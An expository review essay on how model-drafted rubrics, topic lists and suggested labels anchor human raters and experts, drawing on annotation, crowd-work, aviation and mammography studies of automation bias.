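Raters may not need rubrics to be consistent. According to the same survey, comparative judgment can also produce high agreement, and it demands less of raters. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) had assessors grade undergraduate essays with both a holistic and an analytic scale. As the title indicates, the assessors' consistency depended on their experience, not on which scale they used.

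Raters can also make their rubric scores fit an opinion they already hold. Education researchers call this a halo effect, as when a teacher who likes an essay marks it up on every criterion, including ones where it is weak. A halo would partly protect a rater from a bad model-written rubric, since the rater's own view would affect the scores, but it would also make the rubric a misleading record of why the response passed. Yes/no checks probably leave less room for this than five-point scales do, because a rater can be generous about "shows good judgment" but not about whether a response contains a number.

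Sadler's objection may be more serious when the rater didn't write the criteria. A dietitian who writes "recommends a suitable breakfast" knows what they meant and can notice when an answer fits the wording but not the purpose, whereas someone who gets the same line from a model has only the wording to go by.

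## What happens when people start from a model's list of criteria instead of their own?

Developers ask experts to revise a model's draft rubric partly because people who write or approve a rubric can add criteria to it, while raters who have to apply it can't. But an expert who reads the draft first may correct its criteria without thinking of the ones that are missing.

### Four policy experts and a list of 22 topics

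The closest experiment is about topics rather than rubrics. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts identified the topics in interviews about India's AI policy. People can use a topic list, like a rubric, to decide what to look for in a text, but not to judge how good the text is.

The experts worked on four interviews, each about an hour long, and each expert read two. Two experts had no help. The other two received a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had found in the same interviews, and transcripts with paragraphs it had labeled. Each expert made a list, each pair merged its lists, and then all four agreed on a final one.

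| | Unaided pair | Pair with GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|
| Topics on the two individual lists | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics that both members listed | 8 | 6 |
| Topics on the merged list | 27 | 12 |

The experts who were given GPT-4's topics mostly grouped or removed them instead of coming up with new ones. Those who worked without GPT-4's topics often came up with ones more specific to the interviews.

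The merged lists exaggerate the difference, though. The unaided experts listed 14 and 21 topics, 8 of them shared, and kept all 27 distinct topics when they merged their lists. The aided experts listed 14 and 12, 6 of them shared, but cut the 20 distinct topics to 12. So 7 topics of the 15-topic gap come from what the experts listed, and the other 8 from how the pairs merged their lists. The aided pair may have trimmed more because some of GPT-4's topics overlapped, or these two people may have preferred short lists.

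The final list had 20 topics. Eight matched GPT-4's exactly, five combined several of its topics, and two were parts of a broader one. The remaining five weren't on GPT-4's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Each covered little of the interviews, 6.7% on average, but note-takers recorded that experts "adamantly defended" including policing and surveillance. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, perhaps nobody would have raised that topic.

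GPT-4's coverage of 15 out of 20 topics probably overstates how well it did, because half the people who agreed on the final list had started from GPT-4's list. The unaided pair had also seen a little of GPT-4's work, because all four experts read two sample topics before they began, and one of these, on startups, has the same definition word for word on GPT-4's list. This probably made the two pairs more alike. GPT-4's topics were broad partly because its instructions asked for labels "as generalizable as possible".

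Each group had two people, so individual differences could explain much of the result. One unaided expert listed 14 topics, the same number as one of the aided experts. The model was an early 2024 version of GPT-4. A current model would probably miss fewer topics, but experts might then search less carefully for the ones it missed.

### The same experts check GPT-4's labels

In a second stage, the experts applied the final list to four new interviews. Each expert labeled the paragraphs of one interview alone, and checked and corrected GPT-4's labels on another. Choi and colleagues then compared GPT-4's labels with both sets of human labels.

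When experts worked alone, they assigned 44.0% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned (its precision), compared with 71.4% when they had seen its suggestions. The share of the experts' labels that GPT-4 had also assigned (its recall) rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. Both scores rose because the experts' labels changed, since the two comparisons used the same four interviews and the same GPT-4 labels.

The experts also worked much faster, at 225.0 words a minute instead of 96.4. The table shows how much the four of them differed. (Choi and colleagues left Expert 4 out of the speed figures because of interruptions.)

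| | Kappa with GPT-4, alone | Kappa with GPT-4, with suggestions | Words a minute, alone | Words a minute, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| Expert 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| Expert 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| Expert 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | – | – |

Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions, but their agreement with GPT-4 barely rose, whereas Expert 4 went from the lowest agreement to the highest. Each expert worked on different interviews with and without suggestions, so differences between the interviews may explain some of these changes.

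The rise in agreement that Choi and colleagues report is probably real, since kappa rose for all four experts, but its size for experts in general is very uncertain. Their p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ comes from a test that treats every paragraph as a separate observation, although only four people did the labeling. If each expert's change in kappa counts as one observation, the average rise is 0.28 and the p-value is about 0.09.

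Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. But GPT-4 may also have pointed out topics the experts had missed, and the study had no independent set of correct labels to show how often it did. The experts' own reports don't resolve this either, because as a group they gave exactly the same spread of answers before and after the study about how much they trusted a model's recommendations.

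*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* has since tested suggested labels on a larger group of crowd workers. The first stage, where people make the list, seems to have had no comparable follow-up, so it remains the closest thing to a comparison between writing criteria from scratch and editing a model's draft. No separate times are reported for the two pairs, and the speeds from the second stage are for applying a list, not making one. These results therefore offer little support for the "enormous time-savings" that *Rubricon* predicts when experts revise generated rubrics instead of writing their own.

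People don't always defer to a model's list. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) followed researchers who used AI suggestions to find themes in material on Ghanaian education. They changed, deleted and rejected suggestions, added their own, and rewrote neutral wording to convey the strain that teachers and other staff were under. This shows that people can edit a draft heavily, but the study didn't examine what they would have written without any suggestions.

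Writing a list of criteria may also help people work out what they think. In a study of *iRULER* (2026), a tool for writing rubrics and revising essays with them, one expert said making a rubric helped clarify what to evaluate and felt more involving than using a ready-made one. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

### Criteria drift

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have people write their criteria before they see anything from a model, but criteria drift can soon make the list out of date. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift".

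They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes/no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

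Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Their standard task was to check a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets and described them. Six began with GPT-4's suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded five to ten outputs first. All nine eventually asked for GPT-4's suggestions, and they typically removed some and added one or two of their own.

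Eight of the nine people were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. One was unhappy at first to get seven criteria, but deleted some and then found nothing to add. As with the business students who recognized their objectives on a master list, it is hard to know whether people already wanted these things or started wanting them because of the list.

As participants then graded outputs, they wanted to add criteria for new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted item was not a proper noun. After more grading, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three items would fail under the original standard and pass under the later one.

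A list of criteria fixed in advance therefore seems incomplete. One participant who graded outputs before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the prompt, and another who hadn't wished the tool had made everyone read 20 outputs first. Sticking to early criteria can also distort grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

But outputs can influence the criteria that people form while reading them. The developers who relaxed the proper noun rule may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a fault because the model kept making it. A rater who reads ten Lisbon tours without rest breaks could start to see two hours of unbroken walking as normal. Szymanski and colleagues raise the same doubt about the criteria their participants added. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of another evaluation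 tool, notes that people need to see outputs to define criteria but may then write criteria that depend on those outputs.

Some benchmarks make drift part of the procedure. Annotators for *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests AI assistants on office work, revised their checklists after seeing models' responses and an LLM judge's verdicts. If the judge had passed a bad response because a criterion was unclear, they rewrote the criterion. This is a sensible way to repair a vague rubric, but it works best on faults that those responses and that judge expose.

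Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because people were adapting them to what the model produced. But their evidence is thin, since the nine participants had answered a Twitter post about this problem and no comparison group worked without suggestions.

A separate test suggests that it helps to have people choose the criteria. Shankar and colleagues chose the criteria themselves for a model that wrote product descriptions, and EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of bad outputs. A fully automatic system with nine checks caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On a medical task, both systems caught only 33%. The systems also selected their checks by different methods, so the choice of criteria may not account for the whole gain on product descriptions.

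### How much of a draft do experts change?

Several 2026 benchmarks report what experts did with model-written drafts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. GPT-5.5 revised the physicians' original criteria, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119. For each criterion, a Japanese specialist chose the model's proposal or a plain translation, rewrote the criterion, or deleted it.

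In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to advise on hospital patients. Another model, which could see how each patient's care later went, wrote the rubrics. Two orthopedic surgeons reviewed rubrics for spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed rubrics for obesity cases.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in software design proposals. Models drafted 1,709 criteria from discussions in which the software's maintainers reviewed the proposals, and two researchers independently checked every criterion.

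| Benchmark | What the model worked from | Kept | Changed or rejected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHealthBench-L | Physicians' criteria | 80.7% | 14.5% replaced with a plain translation, 4.4% rewritten | 10 |
| CLR-voyance, spine | Records of later care | 83.1% judged relevant | 16.9% judged not relevant, 3.4% edited | 30 |
| CLR-voyance, obesity | Records of later care | 94.0% judged relevant | 6.0% judged not relevant, none edited | 0 |
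| SLR-Eval | Experts' discussions | 76.9% kept by both reviewers | 23.1% questioned by at least one | Not an option |

In every case, the model started from human decisions about what mattered. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how experts would treat a rubric that a model wrote from a prompt alone, choosing the priorities itself. The division of work between model and experts also varied. For JHealthBench-L, GPT-5.5 was instructed not to add, delete, merge or split criteria or change their points, so any such changes had to come from the physicians.

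The figures depend heavily on the reviewer. In CLR-voyance, one of the four physicians, a surgeon, made all 30 additions and 33 of the 38 edits. A study with only the other three would have reported that the rubrics needed no additions.

Nagar and colleagues reasonably take the surgeon's additions as evidence of gaps in the rubrics, but the response on the screen may also have influenced them. In 25 of the 30 cases, the response already met the new criterion, such as mentioning the prevention of blood clots. Only five additions covered something the response lacked, and finding what is missing is the harder part of a reviewer's job.

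A reviewer can pay close attention and still leave the list unchanged. One of the family doctors objected to the responses at length, writing over 300 comments, including dozens about patient details that the model had invented, but didn't edit or add any criteria.

### Good drafts or weak review?

A high acceptance rate can come from a good draft or a careless reviewer. If a share *b* of the draft's criteria are faulty, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those and never rejects a good one, then:

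acceptance rate = 1 − *bc*

If 10% of the criteria are faulty and the reviewer catches them all, the acceptance rate is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 90%. If 40% are faulty and the reviewer catches a quarter of them, the rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.25, which is also 90%. The first reviewer's final list has no faulty criteria, but a third of the second's is still faulty. Researchers could tell these cases apart by planting faulty criteria to estimate *c*, the share that a reviewer catches.

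Hisada and colleagues ran another check, partly because they worried that the drafts might anchor the specialists. Two more physicians reviewed each case without knowing whether the wording came from the model, the translation or a specialist. At least one reviewer flagged 5.0% of the model's proposals that specialists had adopted, compared with 6.7% of the criteria that specialists had rewritten. This is good evidence that the adopted drafts were about as sound as the physicians' own wording, although specialists rewrote only 45 criteria, probably the difficult ones.

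In the same review, 65 of the 1,020 criteria were flagged by at least one physician, but the published agreement rate implies that both gave the same verdict on only about one of those 65. That is roughly the overlap expected from flagging criteria at random. The physicians may sometimes have disagreed only about how serious a fault was, or flagged matters of taste. Otherwise, each missed most of what the other caught, and there were probably more faults that neither found. The budget allowed each physician 15 minutes per case to check about 13 criteria and grade a response.

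The review caught five criteria that still relied on foreign assumptions after a specialist had approved them. The specialist had missed the problem because the criteria looked Japanese at first glance. In one type, the model had substituted an institution's name even though the associated service doesn't exist in Japan.

Adding reviewers helps only if most of them would notice the fault. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted on each candidate criterion, and those with at least two votes were kept. Suppose each expert independently has a 30% chance of accepting a certain bad criterion. The criterion is then kept 22% of the time. If it is plausible enough to raise each expert's chance of accepting it to 60%, it is kept 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single expert.

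The choices reviewers are given also affect how many criteria they accept. Someone who isn't sure about a criterion will often keep it if the only other choice is to delete it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarize clinical evidence, lets physicians answer "unsure" when they review criteria drafted by a script. It has not yet reported how often they choose that answer.

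An acceptance rate cannot show whether a list is missing criteria. Annotators for *RefineBench* (2025), which tests whether models can improve their own answers, judged 96.1% of 854 checklist items appropriate. That percentage would have been about the same if someone had randomly deleted half of the items before the review. The 71 experts for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, could point out missing requirements, but its headline figure of 3,842 recommendations on 32,274 criteria covers only proposals to edit, remove, merge or split criteria.

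Instructions can even prevent reviewers from filling a gap they have noticed. Annotators for *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark of website building, revised checklists from three models. Their instructions were to keep anything that at least two of the models treated as essential, and to add only requirements the user had explicitly mentioned. Under those rules, someone reviewing the Lisbon rubric couldn't add rest breaks, because the user never asked for them.

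## What do experiments on suggested labels show?

The experiments where people used model-written criteria were very small, with two raters for RubricBench and four policy experts for the list of 22 topics. Researchers have studied suggested labels, which people accept or correct, for much longer and with far more participants.

### Faster work and a different kind of error

Linguists used suggested labels early because they needed people to tag a lot of text before a program could learn to tell nouns from verbs. In 1993 the team behind the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of tagged English, reported that tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's tags. It also led to twice as much disagreement and about 50% more errors.

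Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, tested how accurate a program has to be for its suggested labels to help annotators. They trained eight versions of a part-of-speech tagger, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and had two annotators correct the output. With the best tagger, one annotator's time for ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5, and the other's from about 11.5 to 2.5. Only the worst tagger made the work significantly slower. A version trained on 50 sentences, which got nearly a fifth of the words wrong, saved about as much time as the best one.

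The effect on accuracy depended on the annotator.

| | Tagger's accuracy | Annotator's accuracy from scratch | Annotator's accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 1 | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2 | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Annotator 2 | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The best tagger helped the annotator who was less accurate than the tagger, but made no real difference to the one who was more accurate. The poor tagger made the better annotator less accurate. Fort and Sagot found the new mistakes so obvious that they attributed them to a lapse in concentration. The numbers are small (a drop of 2.3 points is about 12 words), and both annotators had already tagged the same sentences by hand.

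The better annotator's errors were also scattered without suggestions, but with the best tagger they tended to match the tagger's typical mistakes, such as labeling a past participle as an adjective. When several people label the same item, a majority vote tends to remove scattered errors but keeps the ones that everyone got from the same program. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions, though they also felt that tagging by hand made oversights more likely.

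Results from medical text are more reassuring. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development*, used dictionaries to suggest labels for diagnoses and symptoms. The suggestions cut annotation time by 3% to 29%, depending on the type of label, without lowering agreement or performance. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which marks identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports, also found that suggestions sped up the work and made little difference to quality. But *SemClinBr*, which presents a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, reports from an analysis of annotators' errors that the tool suggesting labels helped spread inconsistencies through the collection.

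### Whose mistakes do people keep?

Berzak and colleagues could trace the influence of suggestions more precisely because they used two grammar programs that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Five trained students took randomly assigned roles on each of 360 sentences written by learners of English. The first analyzed the sentence from scratch, and the second reviewed that analysis. The third and fourth each corrected a different program's output. Where the three resulting analyses differed, the fifth ranked them without knowing their sources.

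The two programs scored almost the same, at 82.3% and 82.1%, when measured against the version that a person had started. But each program scored about 4 points higher than the other when measured against the corrected version of its own output. The reviewers didn't know whether they were checking a person's work or a program's, so deference to a machine can't explain the difference. They also couldn't approve a label by skipping it, because they had to delete or fill in a mark beside every word.

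The judges preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the program and the type of label. Most of the loss in quality came from mistakes that only one program made. When only one program had given the answer a reviewer approved, judges preferred the human-based version in 74% to 85% of disagreements, compared with 52% to 58% when both programs had given it. So for grammar, a suggestion that two programs shared was nearly as good as a person's answer.

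### Conversations about the pandemic

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested suggestions on a task where several answers can be reasonable, unlike grammar, where rules settle most disputes. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowd workers made over 7,000 annotations. Most of the workers read excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and ticked which of 20 labels applied. The labels included "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions and "Mistrust or Skepticism" of vaccines. Community workers had written the list, so the model only suggested how to apply it.

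Five raters labeled each of 200 excerpts under each condition. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels under the excerpt after the words "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same with "from AI" added. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options. The researchers repeated the second condition with labels from Llama 3.1, and again with excerpts from conversations in Boston, using a different list of 41 labels.

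The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the raters also assigned, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Raters who assigned the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Full agreement reached 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Llama's suggestions had a somewhat weaker effect, with a majority of raters assigning 65% of its labels.

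These percentages cover only labels that the model suggested, so they leave out labels it missed, even those that all five raters spotted. To account for these, the researchers also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model adds labels the raters reject or misses labels they assign. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen its suggestions in plain text, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

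The gain of 0.32 is about 60% of the distance between 0.47 and a perfect score, and the pull was about as strong where people and GPT-4 had disagreed most. On the seven labels with the lowest starting scores, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.71. On the seven with the highest, it rose from 0.66 to 0.87. Both gains closed about 60% of the gap. If raters had weighed each suggestion against their own view, they should have resisted more on labels where GPT-4's idea of the theme was furthest from theirs. (Some low starting scores may just reflect rare labels that unassisted raters overlooked, in which case there was less to resist.)

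Suggested labels can change a study's findings. Unassisted raters marked only 4 excerpts as mentioning data or evidence as a reason for a vaccine decision. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text marked 19, as many as they marked for the wish to get back to normal. A health department would conclude from the first set of labels that data hardly influenced people, but from the second that it was a common motive. According to an appendix, GPT-4 applied the label to only 12 excerpts. One of these counts may be wrong, but if both are right, raters also applied the label to at least seven excerpts where GPT-4 hadn't suggested it, perhaps because seeing it elsewhere had brought it to mind.

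### Were the raters misled?

The experiment can't show whether the raters were wrong to follow GPT-4. In a preliminary test without suggestions, agreement among raters was only low to medium, so a majority of five is an unreliable standard. Someone choosing among 20 boxes will also overlook some that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, includes cases where a model was right and people had missed something. In one, an Italian speaker remarked that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and the annotators had not marked this as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

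A second group of five unassisted raters would have helped. If their majority had matched the first group's labels only about half the time, GPT-4's match rate of 0.47 would look no worse than theirs. If it had matched them much more often, it would be clearer that GPT-4 interpreted the labels differently and had drawn the assisted raters toward its interpretation.

Some evidence supports the second interpretation. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other (average F1 of 0.62) better than either matched the unassisted raters' labels, so the models may share an interpretation of the themes that people don't. For example, GPT-4 scored just 0.20 on "Health Education & Support", and the researchers suspect that it took the label to mean something different. Measured against the labels raters chose after seeing its suggestions, it scored 0.76. For subjective labels like this one, agreement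 between two models is weaker evidence of quality than it was for grammar, because there was no judge to confirm that the shared answers were good.

### Slower, more confident and unmoved by the word "AI"

The suggestions saved no time. Unassisted raters spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those with GPT-4's suggestions. Part of the increase is probably because the assisted raters also answered a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

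Fort and Sagot's explanation of their results suggests why grammar tagging was so different. Someone correcting suggestions has to read the text, which takes the same time however good the suggestions are, and then fix the errors. Suggestions save a lot of time when typing in the answers is the slow part, as it is when every word needs a tag. Annotators working on the conversations only had to tick a few boxes, so most of their work was reading and thinking. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), in which annotators labelled the situations that sentences describe, also found only a small saving.

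On the New York excerpts, however, raters with suggestions reported more confidence, a better understanding of the task and a greater ability to explain the community's concerns, with small to medium effects. They rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful and accurate, although majority votes among unassisted raters had assigned only 40% of the same labels. They failed the test questions mixed into the task about as often as other raters (11.6% overall). Because the researchers had chosen questions with nearly unanimous answers, passing them shows that raters were paying attention but doesn't show whether they judged doubtful cases for themselves.

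Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI changed very little. Their ratings of the suggestions were similar, the average time per excerpt differed by less than a second, and majority overlap with GPT-4 stayed within the same six-point range. Perhaps the raters who weren't told had guessed. Knowing that a suggestion came from AI also doesn't show raters whether it is good, and descriptions that did indicate quality had an effect in the advice research that Bailey and colleagues pooled. A warning such as "unassisted people rejected most of these labels" might have worked better, but nobody tested one.

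### Checking numbers in company reports

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category, "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen all the figures themselves and modeled the wrong ones on real mistakes by language models. Experts had already established the right answers.

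The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether participants who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct value. They also randomly selected half the participants to be eligible for a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results come from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

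| What varied | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the kinds of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Having to enter the correct value | 68%, compared with 66% without the requirement | Fewer rejections, so more missed errors but fewer false alarms |
| Three wrong suggestions at the start instead of three right ones | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |
| A bonus for accuracy | No meaningful difference | Slightly more rejections, too few to matter |

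Each comparison had about 1,390 people per group, which was probably enough to detect an effect on accuracy of much more than two points. The two-point gain from requiring a correct value was no longer significant once Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics.

The extra work probably discouraged some people from objecting, which is how Beck and colleagues interpret the drop in rejections. It may also have led others to recheck the table for the right number and find that the suggestion was correct. That would explain why false alarms fell without a drop in accuracy.

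The stable accuracy is misleading for a developer who wants people to catch a model's errors. Suppose the requirement raises the share of wrong suggestions that people miss by 4 percentage points and lowers the share of right ones they reject by 10 points. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy changes by (3 × 10 − 4 × 4)/7, a gain of 2 points, even though people catch fewer of the model's errors.

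The null results for bonuses and first impressions are less general than they look. Only one participant in ten could win the bonus, so it was worth about 7.5 pence per person on average. People who failed to notice that the first three suggestions were wrong had no reason to trust the later ones less. Habits may also take more than ten tables to form.

### Who catches the errors?

About 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions on their attitudes to AI and automation a week before. Those with less favorable views missed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favorable views.

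However, the skeptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions, and this tendency helped their scores because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, and someone who accepted everything only 43%. Some of the skeptics' advantage may therefore come from a greater readiness to object rather than better judgment. If 90% of the suggestions had been right, the same readiness could have made them less accurate overall, though it would still have helped them catch errors.

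Participants also caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those that gave a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for which numbers count, although those rules were printed on every screen. On another table, the suggestion was right for a technical reason and only 21% of participants accepted it, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they saw. They seem to have checked for visible errors but struggled with errors that required knowledge of the rules.

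### With and without a right answer

The two large experiments each had only half of what researchers need to tell help from harm.

| Study | Participants | Comparison without suggestions | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Sagot | 2 | Yes | Published tags |
| Berzak and colleagues | 5 | Yes | A judge who didn't know the sources |
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | 410 | Yes | None beyond the raters' majority |
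| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | No | Experts' answers |

Participants in the emissions study missed 69% of the errors about rules, but we don't know how many of those tables they would have misread on their own. For the conversations, the suggestions clearly changed people's labels, but whether the labels got better or worse is unknown.

Suggested labels probably influence raters more on tasks without a right answer. A rater who doubts an emissions figure can look for the cell that refutes it, but one who doubts that a speaker's remark about their church shows "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" has no such evidence to look for, and can usually find a reading that makes the suggestion defensible. This fits the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, in which people gave advice more weight on subjective questions. The two experiments can't confirm it, because their tasks, models and measures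 all differed.

Following the suggestion also does a different kind of harm in each task. On the emissions task, following a wrong suggestion puts a false number in a dataset, where someone can later find and fix it. On the conversation task, following suggestions removes the variety in how people understood the speakers, which can't be recovered by checking the excerpts later.

### From answers to criteria

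These results apply most directly to raters who check an LLM judge's verdicts on a rubric, because each verdict is a suggested label. The experiment on conversations closely resembles rating with a subjective rubric. It used the community's own labels, and GPT-4's suggestions still changed which ones raters assigned, which suggests that having people write the criteria isn't enough to protect the ratings. Making reviewers act on each verdict may not be enough either, since reviewers in the study by Berzak and colleagues had to act on the suggested label for every word.

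A list of criteria alone should influence any single verdict less than the suggested labels in these experiments did, though this is an inference. A suggested label gives the rater an answer, but someone who reads "Does the plan avoid stairs?" still has to look at the plan and can presumably answer no as easily as yes.

A rubric's influence may also be harder to notice than that of suggested labels. Developers can count how often raters correct suggested labels, and can compare each label with those of unassisted raters. When a rubric omits a criterion, the rater has nothing to correct. The closest evidence from this research comes from a 2009 study by Fort and colleagues, in which annotators marked names in a text that a program had already marked. As Fort and Sagot describe it, annotators favored the program's marks and failed to notice names it had missed. Fort and Sagot didn't expect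 this problem in grammar tagging, where every word needs a tag and a gap would be obvious. A rubric is more like the task with names, because nothing in it shows where a criterion is missing.

If a rating tool lets people object to a criterion only by writing a better one, they will probably object less often, just as participants rejected fewer emissions figures when they had to supply the correct figure. A rater who vaguely feels that the Lisbon tour rubric is too lenient would have to work out that rest breaks are missing and write a new row. A simple "something is missing" button would take less effort and might record more of these doubts.

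## Are experts harder to steer than crowd workers?

The largest experiments on suggested labels used crowd workers with no special knowledge of the subject. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* leaves to later research the question of whether experts would be less anchored and more willing to reject a model's suggestions. Developers often send their most important rubrics, such as those for medical or legal answers, to experts. No experiment seems to have had experts and crowd workers rate the same work with the same model-written material, so the evidence comes mostly from aviation and medicine.

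### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as an LLM judge's mistaken verdict. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a lack of rest breaks when the rubric has no row for breaks.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated as a warning about cockpit design. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the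 aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. On average, they guessed that the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

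| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct advice | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events with missing or wrong advice | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid still improved performance overall, because it was usually right. At these rates, it would have stopped helping if its advice had been missing or wrong for more than about 20% of events.

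In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Telling them they had to check every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one or giving them a partner. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission, where the aid gives no instruction to check and people have to keep checking everything themselves.

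An incomplete rubric creates the same difficulty. A warning that the rubric may be wrong could make raters examine each row more carefully without leading them to think of a missing one. The error rates don't carry over to rating, because raters don't have to operate a joystick while they read. But the problem isn't limited to students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots for both kinds of error, and Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a related study of pilots flying in pairs.

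### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system but was actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

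| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions from an AI. But RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

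The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the drop doesn't measure over-reliance. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, good suggestions added about 20 points and bad ones took away about 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and so many of its suggestions were wrong.

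In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

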